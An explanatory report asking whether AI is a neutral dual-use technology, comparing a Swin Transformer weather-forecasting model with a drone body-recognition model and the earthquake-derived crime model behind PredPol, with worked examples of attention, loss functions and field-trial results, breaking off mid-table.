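# Dual-use AI: can a technology that serves both climate forecasting and surveillance be judged good or bad?

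## What does it mean to call AI dual-use?

A dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Nuclear physics, the textbook case, led to both radiotherapy and the atomic bomb. Many writers now describe artificial intelligence (AI) as dual-use, and some conclude that AI is neither good nor bad in itself, and therefore that only the people who own and use it deserve praise or blame.

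Two recent models show why that conclusion is tempting. *Otter Weather* (Diaconu, Markou and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather-forecasting model that can be trained on a single graphics processor in under three and a half days. Its forecasts a day ahead beat the best conventional, physics-based forecast by 9.6%. *Unconstrained Body Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Myers, Hill and colleagues, 2025) describes Swin-BIDDS, a model trained to identify people by body shape. It was tested on images taken from drones and from up to 1,000 metres away, with people who had changed their clothes. Both models use the Swin Transformer, a 2021 neural network design for images that compares small patches of a picture within shifting windows (a neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal numbers). The design can process both air pressure maps and photographs of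 pedestrians because both are grids of numbers.

### Civilian and military, beneficial and harmful

*Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) traces the term "dual-use" to the 1990s, when the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, used it to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Arms and export control officials still use it in roughly that way, for items with both civilian and military applications. *Dual use export controls*, the European Union's official summary of its export regulation on EUR-Lex, gives this definition and extends it to software and technology as well as physical goods. The EU's list includes nuclear materials, lasers and avionics.

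The wider sense covers any technology that has a good or harmless main purpose but could also be used for harm its developers did not intend. Righetti and Boulanin adopt this sense for robotics, and it is the one that matters when asking whether AI is good or bad. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early survey of the dangers, already included both senses and treats the beneficial-and-harmful one as more general.

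Dual-use can mean having both civilian and military uses, or both beneficial and harmful ones, and the two senses classify some uses differently. An air force that plans its flights around a civilian weather forecast puts the forecast to military use, but this need not harm anyone. A stalker who uses a commercial facial recognition app to find a former partner does serious harm without any military involvement. Righetti and Boulanin say that military use is not necessarily misuse. The EU export regulation defines dual-use by whether an item has both civilian and military uses, but it also requires a licence to export cybersurveillance equipment that is likely to be used for internal repression.

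Language researchers have tried a narrower definition. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who build language-processing software and received 48 complete answers. They first defined dual use as any task that someone can deliberately turn to a harmful secondary purpose. 56% agreed, but most found the wording vague and wanted to know what counted as a "task" and as "harmful". The final version defines dual use as the malicious reuse of work that its makers developed without harmful intent. It excludes accidental harm, such as translation software that reproduces gender stereotypes, and tools whose main purpose is already harmful. Their example of such a tool is software that predicts whether a convict will reoffend. By contrast, van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, follows an older usage from the same field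 that counts every unintended consequence that makes people's lives worse.

The malicious-reuse definition fits fraudsters and propagandists well but government surveillance badly. A police force that uses Swin-BIDDS to follow demonstrators is using the model for its intended purpose, identifying people, so "reuse" hardly applies. Kaffee and colleagues also exclude what they call sanction, meaning harm that those in power regard as justified. On a strict reading, the definition doesn't cover a state that thinks its surveillance is justified.

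American policy added another meaning. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in its *Glossary*, uses the phrase "dual-use foundation model" from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The phrase refers to a very large model, trained on broad data, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Neither the weather model nor the body-recognition model would qualify, because each learned from a single kind of data. Unsurprisingly, given so many meanings, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system on dangerous AI abilities, found no standard definition of a dual-use AI capability.

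### Models, training data, loss functions and weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model in its glossary as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or classification. Most current models learn from data, without a programmer writing the rules.

Suppose a model predicts tomorrow's temperature by multiplying today's by a number, *w*, which starts at 1. Today is 20 degrees, so the model predicts 20, but tomorrow turns out to be 18. A *loss function* turns the error into a score, often by squaring it, which here gives (20 − 18)² = 4. If *w* had been 0.95, the model would have predicted 19 and the score would have been 1. Training therefore lowers *w* slightly, then repeats the process with other pairs of days from the *training data*, the examples from which the model learns. The number *w* is a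 *weight*. Real networks have millions of weights or more, and training adjusts all of them together.

Otter Weather is trained on records of the global atmosphere from 1979 to 2019. At each point on a grid, the model receives 87 values: six quantities, such as temperature and wind, at each of 13 pressure levels; four more at the surface; and five fixed features of the terrain. It predicts the change over the next six hours, then repeats the step from its own prediction, out to ten days in some tests. The loss measures the difference between the forecast and the recorded weather.

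Swin-BIDDS learned from about 1.9 million images of 4,788 people. Its loss compares three images at a time, two of the same person and one of somebody else. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the loss is high when the two lists for the same person are far apart while the other person's list is close by. To identify someone after training, the model converts a new image into a list of numbers and looks for the nearest match in a gallery of people on file.

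The loss function defines what counts as doing well. A programmer can turn much the same network design into a forecasting model or an identification model, depending largely on the data and the loss function.

### Why a learning method is a stronger case than a knife

Sceptics can object that everything is dual-use. One of the 23 language researchers who answered van Miltenburg's survey called the question ridiculous and pointed out that people can misuse matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink.

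A learning method such as the Swin Transformer has no specific function until someone chooses the training data and the loss. The data can represent air pressure, human bodies, or anything else that people can lay out as a grid of numbers. By contrast, a GPS receiver has one function, which people can use for good or bad purposes. It reports its position whether it is in an ambulance or a missile.

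In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024), Trusilo and Danks similarly contrast AI with civil aviation. Civil aviation technology can carry a missile, but it cannot design a new one, combine readings from many sensors to find a target, or coordinate several weapons at once. AI can do all of these, so it multiplies the powers of other technologies, and they suggest calling it "omni-use". *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of AI and military power, compares AI with electricity because both spread everywhere, keep improving and combine with other inventions, unlike nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers.

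*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) contrasts AI with railways, which spread widely but had no destructive potential, and with nuclear technology, which is destructive but stays mostly in government hands. It describes AI as both widespread and potentially destructive. This overlooks the military use of railways, which have carried many armies to war, but the point about control holds because no one can restrict access to a network design once it has been published.

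A learning method is a better candidate for neutrality than a knife, whose blade limits what it can do. But the models a method produces are not necessarily as general as the method itself. Otter Weather cannot tell two pedestrians apart, and Swin-BIDDS cannot forecast rain. Bengio and colleagues would class both as narrow AI, meaning models for one task or a few similar ones. Foundation models, the large models behind chatbots, keep much of the method's generality because developers train them once and then adapt them to many jobs.

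### Four things that "the technology" can mean

People who argue over whether "the technology" is good or bad are often talking about different things. Four levels need separate names, and a single imagined drone system can illustrate all of them.

| Level | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A general recipe for learning from data: a network design plus a training procedure, before anyone chooses the data | The Swin Transformer, with a procedure that compares images in threes |
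| Trained model | What a method yields after training on particular data | Swin-BIDDS, with the weights it acquired from 1.9 million images |
| System | A trained model joined to sensors, databases, an interface and people, for a task | Swin-BIDDS, a drone camera, a gallery of known people and an operator at a screen |
| Deployment | The running of a system by a particular operator, on particular people or places, under particular rules | A mountain rescue team looks for a missing walker, with photographs from the family |

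Now suppose a police force flies the same drone over a demonstration, with photographs of the organisers in the gallery. The method and the trained model are the same, and only the photographs have changed. Almost everything that makes this case more troubling than the first comes from the deployment: who operates the drone, whom it looks for, whether those people agreed and what happens to them afterwards.

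The example also shows that a method and a model trained with it can differ in their possible uses before deployment. Comparing images in threes could work just as well for telling individual whales apart, but the weights of Swin-BIDDS could not do this, at least without further training, because they were trained on pictures of people. There is some room for argument over what counts as the method. The weather model and the body-recognition model share much of their method if the term covers only the network design, but less if it includes the loss function.

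AI systems can move between good and bad uses at any level, and so can the data, expertise, purchasing arrangements and official categories connected with them. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of emergency work in which people direct groups of drones, gives the example of a flood-mapping system that may later support border surveillance. "Vulnerability assessment" means one thing for disaster victims and another for migrants at a border or an enemy target, so a label that rescuers devised to find people in danger may end up marking people as threats. In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had already asked at which level people should analyse and govern AI's dual-use character. Banning a method, licensing a trained model and making a rule about police drones would each govern it at a different level.

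### Weather is not climate, and surveillance has two senses

Public debate often credits AI with "climate forecasting", a phrase that covers several kinds of work. A weather forecast starts from the present state of the atmosphere and predicts conditions over the next days or weeks. A climate projection looks decades ahead and depends on a chosen scenario. *Climate Projection*, from the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), reproduces the definition of a projection used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, as the simulated response of the climate to a scenario of future greenhouse gases and aerosols, based on assumptions about society and technology that may never come true. Climate prediction falls between the two. Like a weather forecast, it starts from a particular state, but it estimates the actual course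 of the climate over seasons, years or decades, according to the panel's definition as given in the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) *reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*.

Otter Weather forecasts weather rather than long-term climate. None of its 87 values represents carbon dioxide or future emissions, so it can't predict what would happen if emissions halved. Good weather forecasts at low cost are a considerable benefit, but counting the benefits of climate science as well when weighing them against the harms of surveillance would require separate evidence.

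"Surveillance" also needs careful definition. Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, contrast a neutral definition with a negative one. The neutral definition, from Ball and colleagues, is attention to a person or to things that seem to concern that person. A nurse watching a patient's heart monitor fits this definition. The negative definition, from the media theorist Christian Fuchs, is the gathering and use of information in ways that involve actual or potential harm, coercion or domination. Garcia and Katirai choose the negative definition because they study military and police uses, where power and violence are hard to separate from observation.

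Their choice suits their subject, but it would settle this report's question in advance, because if surveillance is harmful by definition, then surveillance technology is technology for harm. The neutral sense leaves the question open. Person re-identification, which means recognising the same person in images from different cameras or times, is surveillance in the neutral sense wherever somebody runs it on people. Whether it is also surveillance in the negative sense depends on how it is used, and perhaps on other things too.

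### The argument from shared methods

The reasoning that leads from cases like these to a neutral technology has three steps:

1. The same AI methods serve good ends and bad ends.
2. Whatever serves both good and bad ends is itself neither good nor bad.
3. So people can judge only the uses of AI, its users and its owners.

The claim about shared methods is factual. Published network designs, training data and loss functions show how much a forecasting system and an identification system have in common. Cases where a method moved between fields, such as the earthquake model that researchers adapted to predict crime, are also evidence.

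Measurement alone cannot settle the claim that a technology with both good and bad uses is neither good nor bad. Philosophers call the underlying view the neutrality thesis, and the dispute is about whether a design can favour some uses over others before anybody uses it. The actual balance of uses still matters, because few people would call a technology neutral if it had one good use for every hundred bad ones. The direction of research matters too, since methods improve fastest on the problems that researchers choose to work on. Garcia and Katirai complain that computer vision researchers, who develop software that interprets images, tend to present their field as purely technical and seldom discuss where its products go.

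The conclusion about uses, users and owners needs evidence from practice on whether a change of owner changes what a system does to people, whether a company that permits some uses and refuses others can enforce the refusal, and whether laws work by restricting uses or by restricting the technology itself. The conclusion also leaves out the people who make the technology. Trusilo and Danks hold AI developers, unlike a hammer manufacturer whom nobody blames for an assault, at least partly responsible for uses they could reasonably have foreseen, whatever they intended.

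The argument also shifts from methods in its first premise to everything short of use in its conclusion, including trained models and whole systems. Evidence that two systems share a network design supports a judgment about the design, but not yet the same judgment about a particular set of weights that can only tell one person from another.

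## Do weather models and surveillance systems use the same methods?

Otter Weather and Swin-BIDDS both build on the Swin Transformer, so they are a good test of the claim that the same AI methods serve good ends and bad ones. They do much the same arithmetic between input and output, but they differ in their data, loss functions and outputs.

### From grid to patches

Otter Weather takes in four maps of the globe at once, six hours apart. Each map is a grid of 121 rows and 240 columns, with neighbouring points 1.5 degrees apart. Each point holds 87 values per map, or 348 across the four. Swin-BIDDS takes in a photograph, which Myers and colleagues crop to one person and place on a black square of 384 by 384 pixels. Each pixel holds three values, for red, green and blue.

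Both models then cut the grid into small squares, or patches. In Otter Weather a patch is two points wide and two high, or about 330 kilometres across at the equator. The network's first layer multiplies the patch's values, along with some numbers for the date and time of day, by learned weights to produce a list of 1,536 numbers. The original Swin design cuts photographs into patches four pixels wide and four high, and its first layer turns each one into a list of numbers in the same way. The globe yields about 7,200 patches, and a photograph 384 pixels on each side yields 9,216. After this step the network handles lists of numbers on a grid, and very little in the program depends on whether they came from weather data or a photograph.

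### Attention within shifting windows

A transformer is a network in which each patch's list of numbers takes in information from the lists of other patches. The operation that does this is *attention*:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For every patch, the network multiplies the patch's list by learned weights to get three new lists, called the query (Q), the key (K) and the value (V). To update one patch, it multiplies that patch's query by each patch's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results to get one score per patch. It divides each score by √d, where d is the length of the lists, so that long lists don't produce huge scores. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The updated patch is the sum of all the patches' values, each multiplied by its share.

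This example uses three patches and lists of length four, so √d is 2. The query of patch 1 is (1, 1, 1, 1), and each value is a single number to keep the example short.

| Patch | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 10 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 20 |
| 3 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 30 |

The new number for patch 1 is 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 20 + 0.09 × 30, or 14.2.

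Suppose these are patches of air and the values relate to moisture. Patch 1 lies over Ireland, patch 2 over the Atlantic just to the west, and patch 3 over southern Spain. The update mixes a good deal of the Atlantic into the description of Ireland and very little of Spain, which is sensible if wet weather is coming in from the west. Now suppose they are patches of a photograph and the values relate to the slope of an outline. Patch 1 shows part of a woman's shoulder, patch 2 her upper arm, and patch 3 the wall behind her. The update adds some information about the arm to the description of the shoulder, which helps to capture her build, and hardly any about the wall. The answer is 14.2 in both cases. In a real network the values are long lists that rarely have such a clear meaning, and Otter Weather runs 16 sets of queries, keys and values side by side, with lists 96 numbers long.

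Comparing each of 7,200 patches with every other would take about 52 million comparisons per layer. The Swin design avoids this by dividing the grid into windows and computing attention only inside each window. Otter Weather's windows are 15 by 15 patches, which cuts the comparisons to about 1.6 million. But a storm that straddles the border between two windows would be split into two unconnected parts, so the next layer shifts all the windows by seven patches, and patches from both sides of the old border now share a window. The network also merges neighbouring patches as it goes deeper, so at Otter Weather's coarsest stage a single window reaches roughly from pole to pole.

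Windows help with photographs because the amount of computation then rises only in proportion to image size. Myers and colleagues trained versions of their model that differed in one respect at a time. Replacing an ordinary vision transformer, which has no windows, with a Swin Transformer raised the share of correct first guesses on their hardest test by 0.7 percentage points. Enlarging the images from 224 to 384 pixels raised it by 7.7 points. The design that the two models share therefore contributed little to body recognition directly, and helped mainly by making it practical to use larger images.

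### Where the two models part

Otter Weather's final layers turn the patches back into a map, while Swin-BIDDS discards the grid and produces one list of numbers for the whole photograph.

Otter Weather's loss function is a weighted version of the squared error. For one variable, such as temperature, it is:

loss = √( average of w × (forecast − record)² )

The weight *w* depends on latitude because lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so a grid point in the far north represents a smaller area than one at the equator. On a planet with only two grid points, one at the equator and one at 60 degrees north, the cosines of the latitudes are 1 and 0.5. Dividing each by their average, 0.75, gives weights of 1.33 and 0.67. If the forecast is 3 degrees wrong at the equator and exactly right in the north, the loss is √((1.33 × 9 + 0.67 × 0) / 2) = √6, or about 2.45. If the 3-degree error is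 in the north instead, the loss is √3, or about 1.73.

Diaconu and colleagues then add up the losses for all the variables. They give air temperature two metres above the ground ten times as much weight as wind or pressure at the surface, and they give upper-air variables less weight the higher they are. The heavy weight on temperature favours what people feel, though they may have chosen it mainly because earlier weather models used it.

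Swin-BIDDS learns from the *triplet loss*, the comparison of images in threes. The usual formula, with distances measured from one image called the anchor, is:

loss = max(0, distance to same person − distance to other person + margin)

Suppose the model turns the anchor into the point (1, 2), a second image of the same person into (4, 6) and an image of another person into (1, 5). Their distances from the anchor are 5 and 3. With a margin of 1, the loss is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3, because the other person's image is closer to the anchor than the second image of the same person. Training adjusts the weights until, for example, the same person's image lands at (1, 3) and the other person's at (4, 6). The distances are now 1 and 5, and the loss is zero because 1 − 5 + 1 is negative. Myers and colleagues make the task harder by choosing, from each batch, the images of other people that the model is most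 likely to confuse with the anchor.

The weather model's loss compares each number in the output with a measured or reconstructed value. The triplet loss has no target output for a single photograph, only for pairs, so someone must first establish which photographs show the same person.

Weather forecasters increasingly use another loss, the continuous ranked probability score, which suits models that produce a set of forecasts rather than one. Diaconu and colleagues used it for a second version of their model. For a pair of forecasts, the score equals their average distance from the truth minus half the distance between them. If the forecasts are 18 and 22 degrees and the truth is 20, the score is 2 − 2 = 0. If both are 22, it is 2 − 0 = 2, because the forecasts were wrong and showed no uncertainty. Like the triplet loss, the score subtracts one distance from another, so training pulls some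 points together and pushes others apart. The resemblance is only formal, but it shows that the two fields share some mathematics even where their tasks have little in common.

The different outputs also lead engineers to change the network. *Vision Transformer for Robust Occluded Person Reidentification in Complex Surveillance Scenes* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that distinguishes authorised from unauthorised people at telecom base stations in China, where equipment often blocks the cameras' view. The network shuffles the patches at random in its last layer so that it does not rely on seeing a particular part of the body in a particular place. On the researchers' own footage, its top match is correct 83.2% of the time, compared with 83.0% without shuffling. Shuffling the patches would ruin the forecasts of a weather model, which has to predict the weather at each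 location.

### What the models learned from, and how well they do

Diaconu and colleagues trained Otter Weather on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that serves national weather services. ERA5 uses a physics-based model to fill gaps in historical observations, so an AI forecaster trained on it still depends on conventional physics for its training data. They tested the model on 2020, the year after its training records end. At 24 hours, averaged over nine variables, it had a 9.6% advantage over HRES, ECMWF's main physics-based forecast. A larger version, with patches one point wide, took about ten days to train on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor and had a 14.9% advantage, about level with GraphCast, a 2023 Google DeepMind model that needed roughly 130 times as much computing.

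The photographs that trained Swin-BIDDS came from nine collections. The largest share, 697,348 images of 995 people, came from BRIAR, which also supplied the long-range and drone images for the tests. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, supported the work. Myers and colleagues say that the people pictured consented to the use of their images in research. They also acknowledge that body identification can threaten privacy and freedom of movement and expression, and list finding missing children and identifying crime suspects among its benefits.

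In the tests, the model ranked everyone in the gallery by similarity to the person it had to identify. The BRIAR gallery held 858 people.

| Test | First guess correct | Correct person in the first 20 |
|---|---|---|
| MSMT17: ordinary cameras, same clothes | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| DeepChange: different clothes | 50.3% | 88.4% |
| BRIAR: all images | 39.1% | 82.3% |
| BRIAR: long range | 28.3% | 73.8% |
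| BRIAR: from drones | 40.5% | 80.1% |

The gap between 94.5% and 28.3% is evidence against the idea that a drone can simply pick anyone out of a crowd. At long range, the model's first guess was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. But the model did not rely on faces or clothes, and a random guess would be right only about once in 858 tries. Narrowing 858 people to a shortlist of 20 that usually includes the right person is already useful to an investigator, and it puts the other 19 people in danger.

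False matches are a further problem. Myers and colleagues also report results at a setting where the model wrongly matches only one in 1,000 pairs of different people. At that setting, it accepted 26.7% of the genuine long-range matches. Searching a gallery of 858 involves 857 comparisons with the wrong people, so this setting would still produce nearly one false match per search on average, and about a thousand in a gallery of a million. These figures are from early 2025, and a current model might well do better.

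### The dispute over Earth-specific design

The Earth's surface has no edges, so the eastern and western edges of a flat world map are next to each other in reality, unlike the left and right edges of a photograph. The map's top and bottom rows lie at opposite poles. Researchers disagree about how far a neural network for weather forecasting should reflect this geometry.

The disagreement is about a detail of the shifting windows. When the windows shift, some patches at one edge of the grid have no partners, so the program wraps them round to join patches from the opposite edge. Opposite edges of a photograph are not next to each other, so the standard Swin design adds a *mask*, which blocks attention between patches that were not originally neighbours.

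Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Searth Transformer*, argue that this practice from photography makes weather models less accurate. They removed the mask between the map's east and west edges, so that information can flow round the globe, and kept the one between north and south. They trained two otherwise identical models, one with their design and one with the standard Swin. Theirs had lower errors for every variable and forecast length they report. It did better at most forecast lengths even when it had completed only the first stage of training and the standard model had completed both. With a further improvement in training, their model predicted a key measure of air pressure patterns usefully for 10.3 days, compared with 9 days for HRES.

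Diaconu and colleagues argue the opposite, that a general-purpose design with few adaptations to the Earth is enough. They removed all the masks, which in effect joins the North Pole to the South Pole. This makes no physical sense, but putting the masks back reduced the error at 24 hours by only 0.17% and increased the compute needed for training by 7%. Encoding positions on a sphere instead of a flat map also changed the error by less than 0.2%.

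These results are less contradictory than they look. Both designs let information cross between the east and west edges of the map. Li and colleagues compared theirs with a network that blocked this exchange, while Diaconu and colleagues tested what happens at the poles. Together, the findings suggest that joining the east and west edges is worthwhile and that the treatment of the poles hardly matters, at least on coarse grids. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) reached a similar compromise in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*. They stripped the Swin Transformer to its essentials, used a plain squared error with no variable-specific weights, and changed the mask so that the left edge of the map meets the right. They found that this model could match the best weather models when trained at sufficient scale. Their largest runs began to fall short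 of the improvement they had predicted, possibly because the historical weather record is limited.

The standard Swin Transformer contained an assumption about edges that suits photographs but not planets. The assumption was easy to remove, though, and the network was still recognisably the same without it. This matters for the claim about shared methods, because progress in computer vision would have been of little use to weather models if they had needed a thoroughly different design. The evidence favours Diaconu and colleagues on the broader point that they didn't, although it doesn't show that their design would be competitive at the much finer resolutions that operational forecasts now use.

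Diaconu and colleagues also tested their network on predicting how sound waves scatter through different materials. Its error after one step was 0.0030, compared with 0.0089 for Walrus, a much more general model for physical simulation. This supports the claim that the design works across different areas of physics, but it is not evidence that the design works on photographs of people. The success of Swin-BIDDS is better evidence for that.

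### Where AI forecasting stands

ECMWF has run an AI model, AIFS, in daily service alongside its physics-based system since 25 February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS beats the physics-based forecast for the great majority of variables and forecast lengths.

Google's WeatherNext 3 is now ahead of it. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that over six weeks of live use in July and August 2026, Google's model was about 10% better on upper-air variables in the first week of the forecast. Most AI models wait for ECMWF's analysis of the current weather, which arrives every six hours and is already out of date by then. WeatherNext 3 also takes in satellite images directly, so it can issue a new forecast every hour. It gives surface conditions on a grid of about 10 kilometres, and temperature and humidity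 on one of about 5. It provides about six hours more warning than its predecessor, which appeared little more than a year earlier, whereas conventional forecasting used to gain about a day per decade.

WeatherNext 3 supplies forecasts to Google Search, the Gemini app and Google Maps, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). It also forecasts wind at turbine height and sunlight at ground level for operators of wind and solar farms. Google DeepMind (2026) found that its earlier WeatherNext model could forecast tropical cyclones three days ahead as accurately as previous models could two days ahead.

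Longer forecasts are harder because most of the information in today's weather is lost after about two weeks. On 4 December 2026, ECMWF announced an experimental AI model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead, a timescale on which farmers, water managers and energy suppliers make decisions (*AIFS-SUBS*, 2026). It is as skilful as the physics-based system between weeks two and six, and anyone can download its weights. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a 46-day forecast takes about 1/200 of the energy of its physics-based equivalent. The comparison is not quite like-for-like, because the physics-based model uses a finer grid and 137 layers of atmosphere to the AI model's 18, but the saving is still large enough to let forecasters run many more forecasts of the same period.

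A six-week forecast is still a weather forecast, not a climate projection. Schloer and colleagues point out that, because of climate change, recent years are more useful than earlier ones for training such a model. This suggests it would be hard for a model that learns only from the past to project the climate of 2080.

These leading systems share less with Swin-BIDDS than Otter Weather does. WeatherNext 3 computes attention on a mesh of triangles that covers the globe, so it has no edges to mask. AIFS-SUBS uses sliding windows like those of the Swin Transformer, but they run along bands that spiral round the Earth. This comparison uses Otter Weather to represent AI forecasting, and that choice makes the overlap look largest.

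### Three degrees of sharing

The answer depends on whether "the same methods" means the same mathematics, architecture or weights.

WeatherNext 3 and Swin-BIDDS both use attention and learn by reducing a loss, as does nearly all current AI. Shared mathematics can be enough to carry an idea from one field to another, as when researchers adapted an earthquake model to predict crime. But it is weak evidence that two technologies deserve the same verdict, since even payroll software and missile guidance both rely on multiplication.

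Otter Weather and Swin-BIDDS have broadly the same architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers in a network, although Otter Weather alters several of the Swin Transformer's components and adds a second half that turns patches back into a map. An engineer who understands one model can quickly understand the other, and both benefit from software that chip makers have tuned for transformers. But moving from one use to the other requires collecting new data, choosing a new loss and training again. Training now takes relatively little compute, and Otter Weather took only a few days on one processor. For a body-recognition model, it is harder to get a large set of photographs with a reliable record of who is in them.

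Otter Weather and Swin-BIDDS do not share weights. The weather model could not take a photograph as input, because its first layer expects 348 values at each point and a photograph has three. However, it is common to start with weights trained for one task and train them further for another. Myers and colleagues did this with a simpler model, BIDDS. They started with weights trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled pictures of animals and everyday objects, then trained them further on images of bodies to tell people apart.

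General language models use the same weights for both purposes. A farmer can ask one to explain a storm warning, and someone else can ask it for help monitoring a neighbour, without any new data, new loss function or further training. The company that runs the model has to decide which requests to allow.

The same language model can serve both good and bad ends. Otter Weather and Swin-BIDDS share an architecture, while most other pairs of AI systems share only their mathematics. The more two uses have in common, the less work it takes to move from one to the other, and the harder it is to restrict one without restricting the other.

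### How an improvement crosses fields

If fields share methods, an advance in one may strengthen another, including a harmful one. Rotary position embeddings are a good example because they moved from language models to weather models in a form simple enough to work out by hand.

Attention by itself does not account for position. In the formula above, the score for two patches depends only on their queries and keys, so moving a patch to the other side of the map would not change the score. The original Swin Transformer adds to each score a learned number that depends on how far apart the two patches are. Rotary embeddings, which researchers devised to represent word order in language models, instead rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position.

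Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0) and the rotation is 30 degrees per position. At positions 3 and 5 they turn by 90 and 150 degrees, so the angle between them is 60 degrees and their score is cos 60° = 0.5. At positions 7 and 9 they turn by 210 and 270 degrees, and the score is again 0.5. At positions 3 and 4 the score would be cos 30° ≈ 0.87. The score depends on the distance between the two items, not on where they are in the sequence.

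Diaconu and colleagues extended this to two dimensions, with one rotation for the row and one for the column, and used it in place of the Swin Transformer's learned numbers. Without it, their errors at 24 hours were about 1.2% higher, and their model did 5.2% worse on the sound-wave problem. Two other methods borrowed from language modelling also helped, a different formula inside each layer (SwiGLU) and a procedure for adjusting the weights (Muon). Muon made only a slight difference to the weather forecasts, but replacing it with an older procedure made the sound-wave model almost 30% worse.

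Diaconu and colleagues also tried two methods that are popular elsewhere in AI: a design that sends each patch to one of several specialised sub-networks, and a form of training in which the model first learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. They dropped both because the gains did not justify the complexity.

Rotary embeddings would also work on photographs of people, because they require only a position for each patch. Research on better weather models could therefore improve surveillance too, but in these examples the methods moved into weather research from other fields. The transformer began in language processing, the Swin Transformer adapted it to images, and weather researchers then adopted the result, along with later improvements from language models. Otter Weather's code is public, and a designer of body-recognition software could learn something from its training recipe,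 but the same techniques were already available from the fields that invented them. Abandoning weather research would do very little to slow surveillance, because both draw on research on general vision and language models.

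## What happened when an earthquake model was used to predict crime?

In 2011 a group of mathematicians and social scientists used a model of earthquake aftershocks to forecast burglaries. Their formula is far simpler than the Swin Transformer, but it moved between fields in much the same way. Two members of the group later founded PredPol, a company that sold daily crime forecasts to police forces. Researchers and journalists have since tested the software in field trials, simulations and an audit, so there is evidence on what changes when police use the method to direct patrols.

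### From aftershocks to burglaries

After an earthquake, another one nearby becomes more likely. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2011), in *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime*, showed that burglaries follow a similar pattern. They measured the time between pairs of Southern California earthquakes less than 110 kilometres apart, and between pairs of Los Angeles burglaries less than 200 metres apart. In both cases, short gaps were much more common than if the events were unrelated. Burglars tend to return to a house, or try its neighbours, because they already know the weak points.

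The model is a *self-exciting point process*, a mathematical description of events in which each event temporarily raises the chance of more. For one area, the version that PredPol's founders later tested with police is:

expected rate = μ + sum over earlier events of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the event)

The background rate, μ, is how often events happen in a place without being triggered by earlier ones. The parameter θ is the average number of further events each event directly triggers, and ω sets how quickly this effect fades.

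Suppose a district has a background rate of 0.1 earthquakes a day, θ is 0.5 and ω is 0.2. Earthquakes struck one day ago and five days ago. Yesterday's earthquake adds 0.5 × 0.2 × e^(−0.2) = 0.082, and the older one adds 0.5 × 0.2 × e^(−1) = 0.037. The expected rate today is 0.1 + 0.082 + 0.037 = 0.219, more than twice the background rate.

Suppose a city block has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, and burglars struck there one day ago and ten days ago. Those burglaries add 0.018 and 0.007, so the expected rate is about 0.035. A second block has a background rate of 0.03 but no recent burglaries. A police force that follows the model will patrol the first block. If neither block has another burglary for ten days, the first block's rate falls to 0.019, below the second's 0.03, and the patrol should move to the second block.

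Nobody knows which burglaries triggered others, so the computer estimates the probabilities. In the earthquake example, if another earthquake struck today, the chance that it was a background event would be 0.1 ÷ 0.219, or 46%. The chance that yesterday's earthquake triggered it would be 37%, and the chance that the older one did would be 17%. The computer calculates these probabilities for every past event, adjusts μ, θ and ω to match them, and repeats both steps until the values barely change.

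Mohler and colleagues had to change little in the seismologists' model. They dropped the term for magnitude, since burglaries have none, and estimated from the data how the effect of each burglary fades. They fitted the model to 5,376 burglaries in the San Fernando Valley in 2004 and 2005, and estimated that earlier burglaries had triggered 13.1% of them, mostly at the same house. They then flagged the riskiest 10% of the area each day. The flagged squares contained 660 of the 2,627 burglaries in the test, compared with 547 for a standard map of recent crime. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) lists other subjects modelled with the same mathematics, including epidemics, wildfires and civilian deaths in Iraq.

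### The trials in Los Angeles and Kent

In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), Mohler, Short and colleagues compared the model with the police's existing crime analysts. For each shift, the algorithm and an analyst separately marked 20 squares, each 150 metres on a side, as likely sites of crime. In Kent, in south-east England, officers never saw the maps. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the researchers scored each method only on days when officers were using the other method's map, so that patrols would not distort the comparison.

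| Division | Crimes inside the algorithm's squares | Crimes inside the analyst's squares | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
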